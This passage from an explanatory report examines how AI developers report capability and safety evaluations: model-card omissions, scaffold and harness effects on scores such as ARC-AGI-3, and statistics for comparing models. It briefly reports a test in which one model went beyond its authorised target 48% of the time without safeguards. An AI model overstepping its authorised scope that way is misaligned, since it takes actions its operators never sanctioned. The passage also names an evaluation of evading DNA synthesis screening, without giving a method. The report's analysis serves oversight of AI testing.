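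Anthropic disclosed both sets of scores and judged that the differences didn't matter for its risk assessment. That seems right, since every score was more than double the expert average. The disclosure still helps anyone who uses the test to track progress from one model to the next.

It is hard to tell which version of Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the virology test. In the summary of its risk findings, Anthropic states that it ran all the evaluations on the final version. Two pages later, it says that several scores on this group of tests came from an earlier helpful-only version, but it doesn't say which ones.

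Anthropic describes some of its newer tests much more fully. In one, designed by Dyno Therapeutics, the model studies measurements of RNA sequences and then designs better sequences. For each attempt, the model had a graphics processor, up to two hours of tool use and up to one million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Anthropic ran eight attempts per model and compared the results with those of 57 people whom Dyno had tested since 2018. These people were told to spend no more than two to three hours on the task.

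Anthropic also tested the model under a second condition, with 24 hours of tool use and eight reports from earlier attempts, and warned that those results weren't comparable with the human scores. Reed and colleagues found that none of the 2025 reports described elicitation in a way that fully met STREAM. Anthropic's description leaves out the prompts, but an outside expert could still use it to judge how hard the company had tried to elicit the model's capabilities.

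In the card, Anthropic also discloses weaknesses in its "DNA Synthesis Screening Evasion" evaluation, which tests whether the model can design DNA fragments that get past the checks made by companies that sell synthetic DNA. Anthropic warns that the automatic scoring may reject some valid designs and accept some that would not produce a working virus, and it plans to drop the test.

OpenAI has improved in a different way. Reed and colleagues recommended that it share more of the "indicative thresholds" it set for its tests, and the Astra card does so for four biology tests. OpenAI (2026) also keeps a dated list of changes to the card, so anyone who quotes a score can check whether it has changed since. On 22 September, for example, it added a note that it had updated some alignment evaluations and put Astra's new results in an appendix.

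Readers still can't tell which results would have changed Anthropic's overall conclusion. Mythos 5.1 exceeded at least one of Anthropic's marks for notable capability on each of the two automated tests for novel biological weapons. Anthropic nevertheless judged it to be below the CB-2 threshold, because experts had found weaknesses such as poor strategic judgement.

The card for Mythos 5.2 has the same problem. Passages quoted by Mowshowitz describe an exercise in which teams used the model to write research plans. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to do the same work without it. The equivalent estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. These numbers are informative, but the quoted passages don't connect them to the threshold.

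Outside testers can supply some of the missing detail. In a report on an unreleased model, SecureBio stated which of two pre-release versions it had tested, how much thinking the model was allowed, what format the answers took and how it corrected for refusals. It also reported that two older models had refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on some tests. With 90% refused, a score corrected for refusals would cover only a tenth of the test, and a reader who didn't know this would trust the score too much.

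### Length and quality

The cards for Astra and Mythos 5.1 are both very long. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online collection of summaries of 28 models, puts the Astra card at about 28,000 words. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages but doesn't give the number of questions in its virology test. Long cards often contain more tests rather than more information about each one. They also make contradictions harder to notice, such as the one about which version of Mythos took the tests.

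A very short report suggests poor disclosure, because it has no room for the details. Campsie and colleagues found that some developers reported dozens of quantitative tests and others only a handful. They also noted that xAI published its first extensive model card in August 2026, for Grok 4.6. For xAI, length alone shows some progress. When a developer already publishes tens of thousands of words, a reader learns more from choosing one important test and checking whether the report gives the number of questions, the version tested, the elicitation method and the baseline than from the report's length.

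### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the best-known ranking of developers' openness, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the average score rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 six months later. The average fell to 40 in the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), in which IBM came first and xAI and Midjourney came last.

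The scores of 58 and 40 aren't directly comparable because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators, made several existing ones stricter, and scored a different group of companies. Four of the 13 companies, including xAI and Midjourney, were new to the ranking. A company could have published the same information in both years and received a lower score in the second.

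How the researchers gathered information may also have affected the ranking. Seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, submitted their own transparency reports. The researchers had to prepare the reports for Anthropic, xAI and four others, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The companies that took part may have had an advantage because they know where they have published each detail.

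The Index is also a weak guide to evaluation reporting because it covers a company's whole approach to its models. One original indicator was whether the developer disclosed the wages of the workers who prepared its data. A developer could score well by publishing a lot about its data and workforce without reporting how it elicited its model's abilities. The 2025 edition scored o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, the same generation of models that Reed and colleagues examined, so it doesn't show whether disclosure improved in 2026.

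### Why developers leave details out

The simplest explanation for these omissions is that nobody was asking for the missing details. Google could hardly have left out human baselines in 2025 to protect a secret, since the expert scores were in published papers and both OpenAI and Anthropic reported a baseline for the virology test. OpenAI and Anthropic had no obvious reason to hide confidence intervals that Google was willing to publish. When competitors omit different details about the same test, they are more likely to be following habit than withholding something dangerous or commercially valuable.

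The law has done little to change these habits in public reports, since California requires only summaries and the EU has developers send most of the detail to a regulator. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure. The report covers what happens after a model's release rather than testing, but disclosure of test results follows the same pattern. A developer that has sent a full account to officials may see less reason to publish one.

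Time pressure is also a plausible cause. Free Systems lists seven Anthropic models released between April and September 2026, and each new model needs its own tests and documentation. A team in a hurry might skip a new human baseline or extra test runs, which take weeks to organise or require a lot of computing. Time pressure doesn't explain as well why a team would leave out facts it already has, such as the number of questions. Reed and colleagues point out that developers could fix many omissions by summarising a few details from a benchmark's original paper.

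Safety is a good reason to withhold some information. A sample question about a dangerous virus could help an attacker, and so could a full account of the prompts that got the best answers from a model. But OpenAI published sample questions in 2024 with the most sensitive parts removed, and other developers could usually do the same. Developers may also worry that a published question will end up in training data and spoil the test, but one question out of several hundred would do little damage. Safety gives developers almost no reason to leave out confidence intervals or the number of experts in a baseline.

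Commercial secrecy probably matters most for elicitation, because the prompts and software that make a model perform well in a test can also make it perform well for customers. This could explain why none of the three reports in 2025 fully described elicitation. Anthropic's account of the RNA test suggests that developers can share time limits, tools and the number of attempts without revealing much of commercial value.

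The most troubling possibility is that developers leave out details that would make their models look dangerous or their tests look weak. Google's missing baselines made Gemini 2.5 Pro look less capable than it was. But OpenAI and Anthropic published baselines that their models had beaten, and Anthropic volunteered its doubts about the DNA test. Three reports are too few to show whether omissions are more common when results are bad. Both audits start from published results, so they can't detect a test that a developer ran and never mentioned.

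Outside testers sometimes publish results that a developer might prefer to play down. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refused more than 90%. OpenAI deserves credit for giving SecureBio early access.

But outsiders can't always fill the gaps, which partly explains why so few scores in the Evaluation Cards database have a second source. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluations on Claude Fable 5. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, Anthropic's rules on keeping user data would have exposed the foundation's private questions. A result can therefore be missing even when nobody is trying to hide it. In this case, the foundation was protecting its test and Anthropic was applying a policy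 meant to prevent misuse.

A regulator can ask for the missing number of runs or the version tested without first working out why the developer left it out. A developer that simply forgot should be able to supply it within a day. If the developer refuses or no longer has the records, the regulator has reason to trust the result less.

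## Why do scores on the same test differ between developers and tools?

Two careful testers can run the same test on the same model and publish very different scores. They may phrase the questions differently, give the model different tools or stop at different points. In Reuel and colleagues' database, scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of the groups where several organisations reported the same metric. Readers who don't know about these choices can mistake a change in the test for a change in the model, or miss a real change because the test was too easy to show it.

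### Answer format

In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the older o1 had both scored 59% on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a format in which the model chooses one answer. SecureBio later tested both models in a harder format, in which they had to pick every correct answer. According to Reed and colleagues, o3 then scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

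A model can often choose one right answer with partial knowledge, for instance by eliminating implausible options. To pick every correct answer, it has to judge each option. Suppose, to simplify, that every question has five options and the model judges each independently. A model that judges about 81% of options correctly would get 35% of questions entirely right (0.81⁵), and one that judges about 85% correctly would get 44% entirely right (0.85⁵). An improvement of four points per option would therefore be enough to produce the nine-point gap between o1 and o3.

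Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have reached saturation. It could still be saturated even though 59% seems low, because a test can stop distinguishing between models well below 100% if the remaining questions are ambiguous or have faulty answer keys. OpenAI had also used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one. This probably doesn't explain the result, because in each comparison o1 and o3 took the same questions.

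Someone using OpenAI's o3 report to decide whether o3 needed stricter safeguards than o1 would have seen no improvement in virology performance. OpenAI did state which format it had used, though, and SecureBio published its recommended format only after the report came out.

Formats also differ in how much a model gains by guessing. On questions with four options, random guessing averages 25%, so a score of 40% is only a fifth of the way from guessing to a perfect score (15 of the 75 points). Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs and collects benchmarks, rescales multiple-choice scores this way before combining them with others. Guessing gains almost nothing when the model has to write its own answer, so 40% on a written test usually shows more knowledge than the same score on a multiple-choice test.

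### Testing software

The code that runs a test can change the score even when the questions and format stay the same. The best-known case, from 2023, involved MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated why Meta's LLaMA 65B was doing so badly on Hugging Face's public leaderboard. LLaMA scored 63.6% with the benchmark's original code and 63.7% with HELM, a testing suite from Stanford University, but only 48.8% with the evaluation harness from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. LLaMA also ranked below a rival model, Falcon 40B, with EleutherAI's code but above it with the other two.

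The three programs identified the model's answer in different ways. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The original code compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest as the answer. HELM used the text the model generated, so the model got no credit if that text began with anything other than the right letter. EleutherAI's code compared the probabilities of the full answers, each consisting of a letter and the text after it.

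Open Evals' *What is model evaluation about?*, a guide from a team at Hugging Face, describes the biases in these methods. Comparing only the listed options can overstate the ability of a model that would have written something else if allowed to answer freely. Comparing full answers can favour short ones, because the probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Two tokens with a probability of 0.4 each come to 0.16, while four tokens at 0.5 each come to about 0.06. Unless the tester corrects for length, the short answer scores higher even though each token of the long one was more likely.

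This problem has become less common because most companies that offer models over the internet don't reveal token probabilities, so testers have to score the text the model writes. But prompts and settings still differ. In October 2024 Anthropic reported 65% for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, while Epoch AI measured about 55% over 16 runs. Epoch thought the settings were responsible but couldn't identify which ones, because testers often don't report their prompt or temperature.

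More recent results on the same test, GPQA, are reassuring. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI compared four popular testing tools and found that each used a different prompt and that their default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. But when Epoch varied the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's gpt-oss, the average score ranged only from 74% to 80%, and a difference that small could be due to chance on a test with so few questions. Epoch also found that developers' own GPQA scores now match independent runs.

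The connection to the model can cause larger errors. Many companies offer the same open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), and Epoch found that the model's score depended on which company's servers ran it. Some returned empty or cut-off answers, and others rejected requests when they were busy. Epoch counted these errors as wrong answers in this experiment, so a model that would normally score 80% would get 72% if one request in ten failed. Epoch also found that one of Amazon's services never received the setting for how long gpt-oss should reason. The model therefore performed the same at all three reasoning levels, which could have led a reader to conclude that extra reasoning didn't help.

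Developers have reported similar effects from the interface, the set of commands that a program uses to communicate with a model. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, found that its model scored 23 percentage points higher on tau-bench, a customer service test, through its own interface than through the standard one that many testers use. An outside tester who chose the standard interface for convenience would have badly underestimated the model.

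### The two scores on ARC-AGI-3

For agent tasks, the scaffold can affect scores more than anything else the tester chooses. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, Epoch found that changing only the scaffold shifted scores by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking.

ARC-AGI-3 shows a much larger gap. The benchmark consists of simple puzzle games without instructions, which *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes as a test of exploring, inferring goals and planning. The score depends partly on how many actions a model needs compared with people. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a scaffold adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to an ARC Prize announcement quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

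The two scaffolds differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted one also keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, struggled without these features. The official software discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest part. With both problems fixed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

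ARC Prize published fuller results for GPT-6 Astra, the September predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Cost | Adapted scaffold | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
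| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The reasoning setting changed scores by up to 45 points with the standard scaffold, but hardly at all with the adapted one. Even the lowest score with the adapted scaffold was far above the best score with the standard one. The adapted runs also cost less at every reasoning setting, so the gain didn't come from spending more.

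OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, put the 99.9% in its opening paragraph. ARC Prize published both scores the same day, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. Comparing the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8% gives a gain of 92 points in two months, but the gain between the two models' standard scores is 55 points, assuming ARC Prize hadn't changed its standard scaffold in the meantime. That is still a very large improvement, but much of the apparent gain came from the change of scaffold.

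Which score to use depends on the decision. A buyer who plans to run GPT-6.2 Astra through OpenAI's own products should use the 100% score, because those products keep the model's reasoning and summarise long conversations. A government worried about misuse should also start from the higher score, since an attacker with ordinary access can use the same features. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure a dangerous ability, but scores on a test of cyberattack skills could easily have a similar gap. If a safety framework set an 80% threshold on such a test without specifying the scaffold, a developer could report 70% and truthfully say its model was below the threshold.

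The standard score is more useful for tracking progress because the adapted score had almost no room to rise. Between September and November, the standard score rose from 62.7% to 70.3%. The easier condition also made improvement harder to see on the virology test.

The two companies' models rank differently on standard and adapted scores. Mowshowitz's review *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a standard score of 79%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. Astra leads by 100% to 97.72% in ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per model, apparently the adapted one, and has no column for the scaffold. Neither ranking is wrong, but a newspaper or a minister's briefing is likely to include only one.

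### Attempts and budgets

A tester who allows several attempts at each task will usually report a higher score. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a task on one attempt, and the attempts are independent, then over *k* attempts

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Here 1 − *p* is the chance of failing once, and raising it to the power *k* gives the chance of failing every time. With *p* = 0.3 and *k* = 5, the formula gives the 83% in the earlier example, so two developers with equally capable models could publish scores of 30% and 83%.

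Readers can't use this formula to convert one developer's average into another's, because a model rarely has the same chance of solving every task. A model that always solves the same 30 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 70 will score 30% no matter how many attempts it gets.

The programmer Simon Willison notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on a test of reverse engineering, which means figuring out how a program works without its source code. If every task were equally hard, Astra would succeed on about 70% of single attempts, because 1 − 0.3⁴ is roughly 99.2%. If it instead solved 99.2% of the tasks on the first attempt and never solved the rest, its single-attempt score would also be 99.2%. Its actual single-attempt score could be anywhere between 70% and 99.2%, so a competitor's single-attempt score of 80% might be better or worse.

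Counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds makes sense for an attacker who can check each result, but a company that wants to automate customer refunds needs the model to succeed every time. The Princeton researchers' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) uses the example of an agent with a 70% success rate. Such an agent would succeed five times in a row only 17% of the time (0.7⁵).

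Choosing the best of several settings has a similar effect to allowing more attempts. The 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra was the highest of six results, and the model scored slightly lower at maximum effort than at high effort. For its combined index of capabilities, Epoch takes each model's highest score across settings such as reasoning effort, to capture the upper end of what the model can do. The aim is sensible, but the method favours models that testers have tried in more configurations.

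Limits on tokens and time also affect scores, especially for reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Epoch found that the larger version of gpt-oss needed more than 32,000 tokens for GPQA Diamond and that some companies offering the model set lower limits. Epoch left those companies out of that test. Their scores would have reflected the token limit as much as the model's knowledge of science.

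When a test has a time limit, slow servers can lower the score. Suppose an agent normally needs 50 minutes for a task with a one-hour limit. If slow servers make the task take a third longer, the agent needs about 67 minutes and fails. In an engineering article, Anthropic reports that pass rates on agent tests seem to vary with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, though it hasn't measured this effect formally. A developer testing on its own computers can presumably avoid much of the delay that outsiders face.

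A larger computing budget can also raise a score substantially. In December 2024, an early version of o3 scored 75.7% on the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark within a spending limit of $10,000. With 172 times as much computing, it scored 87.5%, roughly halving the share it missed, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. Few users would pay so much more for that improvement, but a government assessing a well-funded attacker would want to know about it.

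### Model version and safeguards

OpenAI later released a different version of o3 from the one ARC Prize had tested. ARC Prize added a note to its article after OpenAI confirmed this, but by then the scores had been public for months under the name "o3". Anyone who bought access because of the 87.5% score would have received a model with a much smaller computing budget.

The same model can behave very differently with and without safeguards. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when it faces a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and Astra did so 0% of the time. The sentence reporting these results doesn't specify whether Astra's safeguards were also off. If they were, the comparison shows that the model itself behaves much better. If they were on, some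 of the improvement could come from the safeguards, and an attacker who got past them might find a smaller difference between the two models.

In capability evaluations, refusals can likewise make the more cautious of two developers' models look like the less capable one.

### Graders and question sets

When an autograder marks written answers, changing the grader can change the score. Suppose a model answers 50% of the questions correctly. A lenient grader that accepts one wrong answer in ten would give it 55%, while a strict one that rejects one right answer in ten would give it 45%. The size of the error depends on how many questions the model answers correctly, so a reader can't correct for it by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. For a model that answers 90% correctly, the same two graders would give 91% and 81%.

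Some tests also use a second AI model within the task itself. In tau-bench, for example, one plays the customer. If the simulated customer gives confused instructions, even a capable agent may fail as a result. Epoch warns that the choice of this second model can substantially affect the score.

Benchmarks also change while keeping the same name, sometimes to correct mistakes. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, had errors in 43% of the items in its first three tiers and 40% of those in Tier 4, and Epoch now uses scores from the corrected second version wherever they exist. If no model can get credit on a faulty item, even a perfect model would have scored only about 60% on the old Tier 4. Scores of 45% on the old Tier 4 and 75% on the new one could therefore reflect the same ability, since 45 is 75% of 60. In its September announcement, OpenAI labels its FrontierMath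 chart "v2" but omits the version when it claims that Astra "saturates" Tier 4 with 98%.

Testers sometimes leave out part of a test for practical reasons. According to Epoch, OpenAI ran only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of difficulties with its testing infrastructure. Suppose a model solved 70% of those 477. Its score on the full set would be 66.8% if it failed all 23 missing problems and 71.4% if it solved them all. The omission couldn't have changed the score by more than a few points, but competing models are often only a few points apart.

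### Human baselines from other conditions

Developers often compare a model with people who took the test under different conditions. The virologists in SecureBio's study had to pick every correct answer and averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's figure for o3 in the easier single-answer format is 59%, or 2.7 times the virologists' average. In the virologists' format, o3 scored 44%, or twice their average. o3 scored higher than the virologists either way, but a weaker model that scored 30% in the single-answer format might look better than them and still do worse on the test they took.

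ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public on ARC-AGI-3 and reports that humans can solve every game, but a typical person wouldn't necessarily score 100%. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among people who completed it, which excludes everyone who failed. OpenAI used ARC Prize's gameplay records to estimate that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. By that estimate, a model that scored 60% would do better than the average person but fall far short of the official standard. The lower figure benefits OpenAI, but it is more relevant to whether AI has overtaken ordinary people.

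The tools can differ as well. In another experiment, ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a scaffold for writing and running code, and the model built a maze solver and software to predict how guards would move. The human testers had no such tools, or even a scratch pad. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and doesn't compare them with human results.

### Should every model get the same settings?

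ARC Prize originally used the same plain scaffolding software for every model because it wanted to expose weaknesses and compare models fairly. If each developer supplied its own scaffold, readers couldn't tell whether a higher score came from a better model or a better scaffold. Epoch adds that customising the scaffold for each model risks "hill-climbing", where a tester keeps adjusting the scaffold until the score on that particular test goes up.

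Two results show how much engineering can contribute. In an article promoting its product, Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with that product. The official score is 30.16%, and the gap of about 70 points is nearly twice the one that ARC Prize measured for GPT-6 Astra. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-source model, and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, running on a single graphics processor for nine hours. This score is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score, although the two may have played different games. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices together, so it does not show that Qwen is the stronger model.

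OpenAI objects that identical settings don't treat all models equally. It trains its models to keep their private reasoning throughout a task, and its products work that way, so a scaffold that discards the reasoning tests them under conditions they weren't built for. People also disputed whether the official test was identical in practice. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize may have used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features available in Anthropic's. If so, the same testing code gave Claude an advantage.

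François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, responded that general settings are acceptable if the developer didn't create them for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer can use them, but that software built to solve the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, is not allowed. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

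OpenAI's two settings seem to meet this standard, and its argument is persuasive for anyone who wants to know what customers can do with the model. The standard will be harder to apply in other cases, because a developer could create a general feature for its products and then adjust the details until its benchmark scores improved, and outsiders would struggle to detect this. Even OpenAI changed slightly more than the two settings in its experiment. It also replaced the limit of 175,000 characters with one of 175,000 tokens, though it says the two limits are very similar for these games.

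The experiment was much weaker evidence that Sol was better than Claude Opus 5. OpenAI had improved the settings for its own model and compared the result, 38.3%, with Opus's official score of 30.2%. Nobody had yet made a similar effort for Opus. The comparison also seems to have mixed different sets of games. Sol's 38.3% came from the public set, where it had scored 13.3% even before the change, compared with 7.8% on the official leaderboard.

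Testers who want identical conditions must still choose whether to give every model the same reasoning setting, number of tokens, amount of time or budget, and each choice would favour different models. GPT-6 Astra cost about $38,000 to test at low effort with the standard scaffold and about $26,000 at maximum effort, so limiting reasoning to save money would have raised the cost and lowered the score, while limiting spending would have had the opposite effect.

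ARC Prize now reports both scores and labels the scaffold on its leaderboard. Epoch similarly thinks a standard scaffold is usually enough to compare models, but that assessing the most advanced capabilities requires leading products such as Anthropic's Claude Code. NIST's draft guidance includes both comparability and performance optimisation among its principles for designing a test, according to the Princeton researchers' comment. In a single run, testers will often have to sacrifice one for the other.

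A tuned score is usually the better starting point for safety decisions, but it shows only what the tester managed to achieve. A small developer with little money for engineering may publish a low score for a dangerous model, and a better-funded group could later get a much higher score from it. OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that even a large developer can overlook a simple change that triples a score until an embarrassing result prompts it to look.

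## What does a fair comparison between models require?

A fair comparison between two models requires matching test conditions and a score gap too large to be due to chance. Even under identical conditions, the weaker model can score higher by luck. Checking whether chance could explain the gap is easier than checking the conditions, because it takes only a simple calculation from the two scores and the number of questions.

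### How large a gap can chance produce?

In the example from ISED, one model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 87. The 100 questions are a sample of the similar questions the tester could have asked, and a different sample could have given different scores. A 95% confidence interval accounts for this by using a method that produces a range containing the model's true score in 95% of repeated tests. The interval runs from about 74% to 89% for the first model and from about 79% to 92% for the second.

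To find out whether the second model is better, a reader needs the uncertainty in the gap between the scores. A score's standard error is the typical size of its chance error. For a model that gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*). If the two models answer separate samples of questions, their errors combine according to a formula in Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*:

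standard error of the gap = √(0.83 × 0.17 ÷ 100 + 0.87 × 0.13 ÷ 100) = 0.050, or 5 points

The margin of error is 1.96 times this standard error, or 9.9 points. The second model scored 4 points higher, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 6 points in the first model's favour to about 14 in the second's.

By convention, a gap is statistically significant if equally good models would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. A four-point gap reaches that level when the margin of error falls to four points:

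*n* = 1.96² × (0.83 × 0.17 + 0.87 × 0.13) ÷ 0.04² ≈ 610 questions per model

Even 610 questions may be too few. If the true gap is four points, about half of tests this long would measure a smaller gap that isn't statistically significant. A tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap needs about 1,250 questions per model. SecureBio's virology test has 322 questions and TroubleshootingBench has 156.

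The difference between two models' scores can be statistically significant even when their confidence intervals overlap, so the rule some readers use of checking only for overlap is too strict. With 610 questions, the intervals would run from 80% to 86% and from 84% to 90%, and the gap between the scores would be just large enough to be significant.

The standard formula also becomes unreliable on small tests. In simulations of 100-question tests by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals that should have captured the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every question wrong, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, as if the model were certain to fail every similar question. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which gives the range of 74% to 89% in ISED's example.

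Related questions add uncertainty. TroubleshootingBench has three questions on each of 52 laboratory procedures, and a model that knows a procedure well may get all three right. If the 156 answers are independent, GPT-6 Astra's score of 48.44% has a margin of error of 7.8 points. If the three answers on each procedure are always all right or all wrong, the test effectively has only 52 questions and the margin is 13.6 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) proposed a correction based on how much the answers to related questions agree. Readers can't apply it to a total score alone, because it requires the results for each procedure.

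### Comparing answers question by question

Comparing two models usually takes fewer questions if both answer the same ones. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares this to school exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's questions may have been easier. If both students sat the same exam, a difference in difficulty can't explain the gap.

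On a shared test, questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, contribute nothing to the gap. The margin of error therefore depends on *d*, the share of questions that exactly one model gets right. For a four-point gap,

margin of error = 1.96 × √((*d* − 0.04²) ÷ *n*)

The table applies this to the models that scored 83 and 87. Its first row assumes that one model's success on a question doesn't help predict the other's, so it matches the earlier calculation.

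| Only the first model right (per 100) | Only the second model right (per 100) | Margin of error with 100 questions | Questions needed for a four-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.8 | 14.8 | 9.9 points | 610 |
| 4 | 8 | 6.7 points | 285 |
| 1 | 5 | 4.7 points | 140 |

Models tend to get the same questions wrong. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many tests, comparing them question by question roughly halves the number of questions needed. For the four-point gap, that means about 300 questions instead of 610.

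Averaging several runs also helps, because a model may answer the same question differently each time and averaging removes much of this variation. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, two models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant if the tester treats their answers as separate samples. Comparing the models question by question lowers this to 8 points, and averaging several runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

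This comparison requires each model's result on every question. A reader who has only the totals of 83% and 87% can't tell which row of the table applies. If a test's questions are too dangerous to publish, developers could still allow the comparison by publishing only the question numbers, each marked right or wrong.

Ranking many models also requires a correction for the number of comparisons. If six models were equally good, testing all 15 pairs at the 5% level would still produce 0.75 false differences on average. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, scored six models on 1,497 questions and concluded that ranking claims are reliable only when the analysis accounts for both the shared questions and the number of comparisons. Even on a test with a few thousand questions, a two-point gap is often within the range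 of chance, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations.

### These questions, or questions like them?

Suppose a model always gets the same 83 of 100 questions right. Its score on those questions is exactly 83%, however often the tester repeats the test. Its score on other questions of the same kind is uncertain, and the interval of 74% to 89% describes that uncertainty. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls the score on the test questions benchmark accuracy and the score on other questions of the same kind generalised accuracy. NIST published the report in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3.

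A developer that reports "83%, plus or minus 0.5" may have measured only how much the score varies between runs. That measurement is enough for a company checking whether an update has broken a fixed set of tasks. A government assessing a weapons risk needs to know the model's generalised accuracy, meaning its expected accuracy on similar problems outside the test, because an attacker's problems will be different.

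Keller and colleagues analysed results from 22 models on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The usual calculation treats each question's result as one draw from a larger pool. They found that this makes the interval too wide for benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the benchmark's own questions. The calculation is valid for generalised accuracy, which is accuracy on similar questions, although testers can narrow that interval by running each question more often. When testers calculate both intervals correctly, the one for generalised accuracy is wider. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, points out that two models may therefore differ significantly on a benchmark's own questions but not on similar ones.

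Keller and colleagues also tried a generalised linear mixed model, which is common in other fields but rare in AI testing. It estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty from the answers. The scores were similar to those from the simpler methods, but the uncertainty intervals were narrower. This extra precision depends on assumptions about the data, such as how difficulty varies between questions. Testers can check some of these assumptions, but readers need to know that the testers made them.

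The difficulty estimates showed that GPQA Diamond's chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard each question was for the models. A developer that calls a test "expert-level" has therefore not shown that it is hard for a model.

The method can also distinguish between tasks with the same average score. In BIG-Bench Hard, models averaged about 83% on both a task that involves reading simple tables and one that involves judging whether arguments are valid. The models answered each table question more consistently, so asking it again would change the result less often than on the argument task. However, their performance varied more from one table question to another.

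These methods deal only with chance. If one developer allows five attempts per question and another allows one, the gap between their models' scores will partly reflect the extra attempts. Even with 10,000 questions, the estimate of that gap would be very precise but still biased.

### One evaluator for every model

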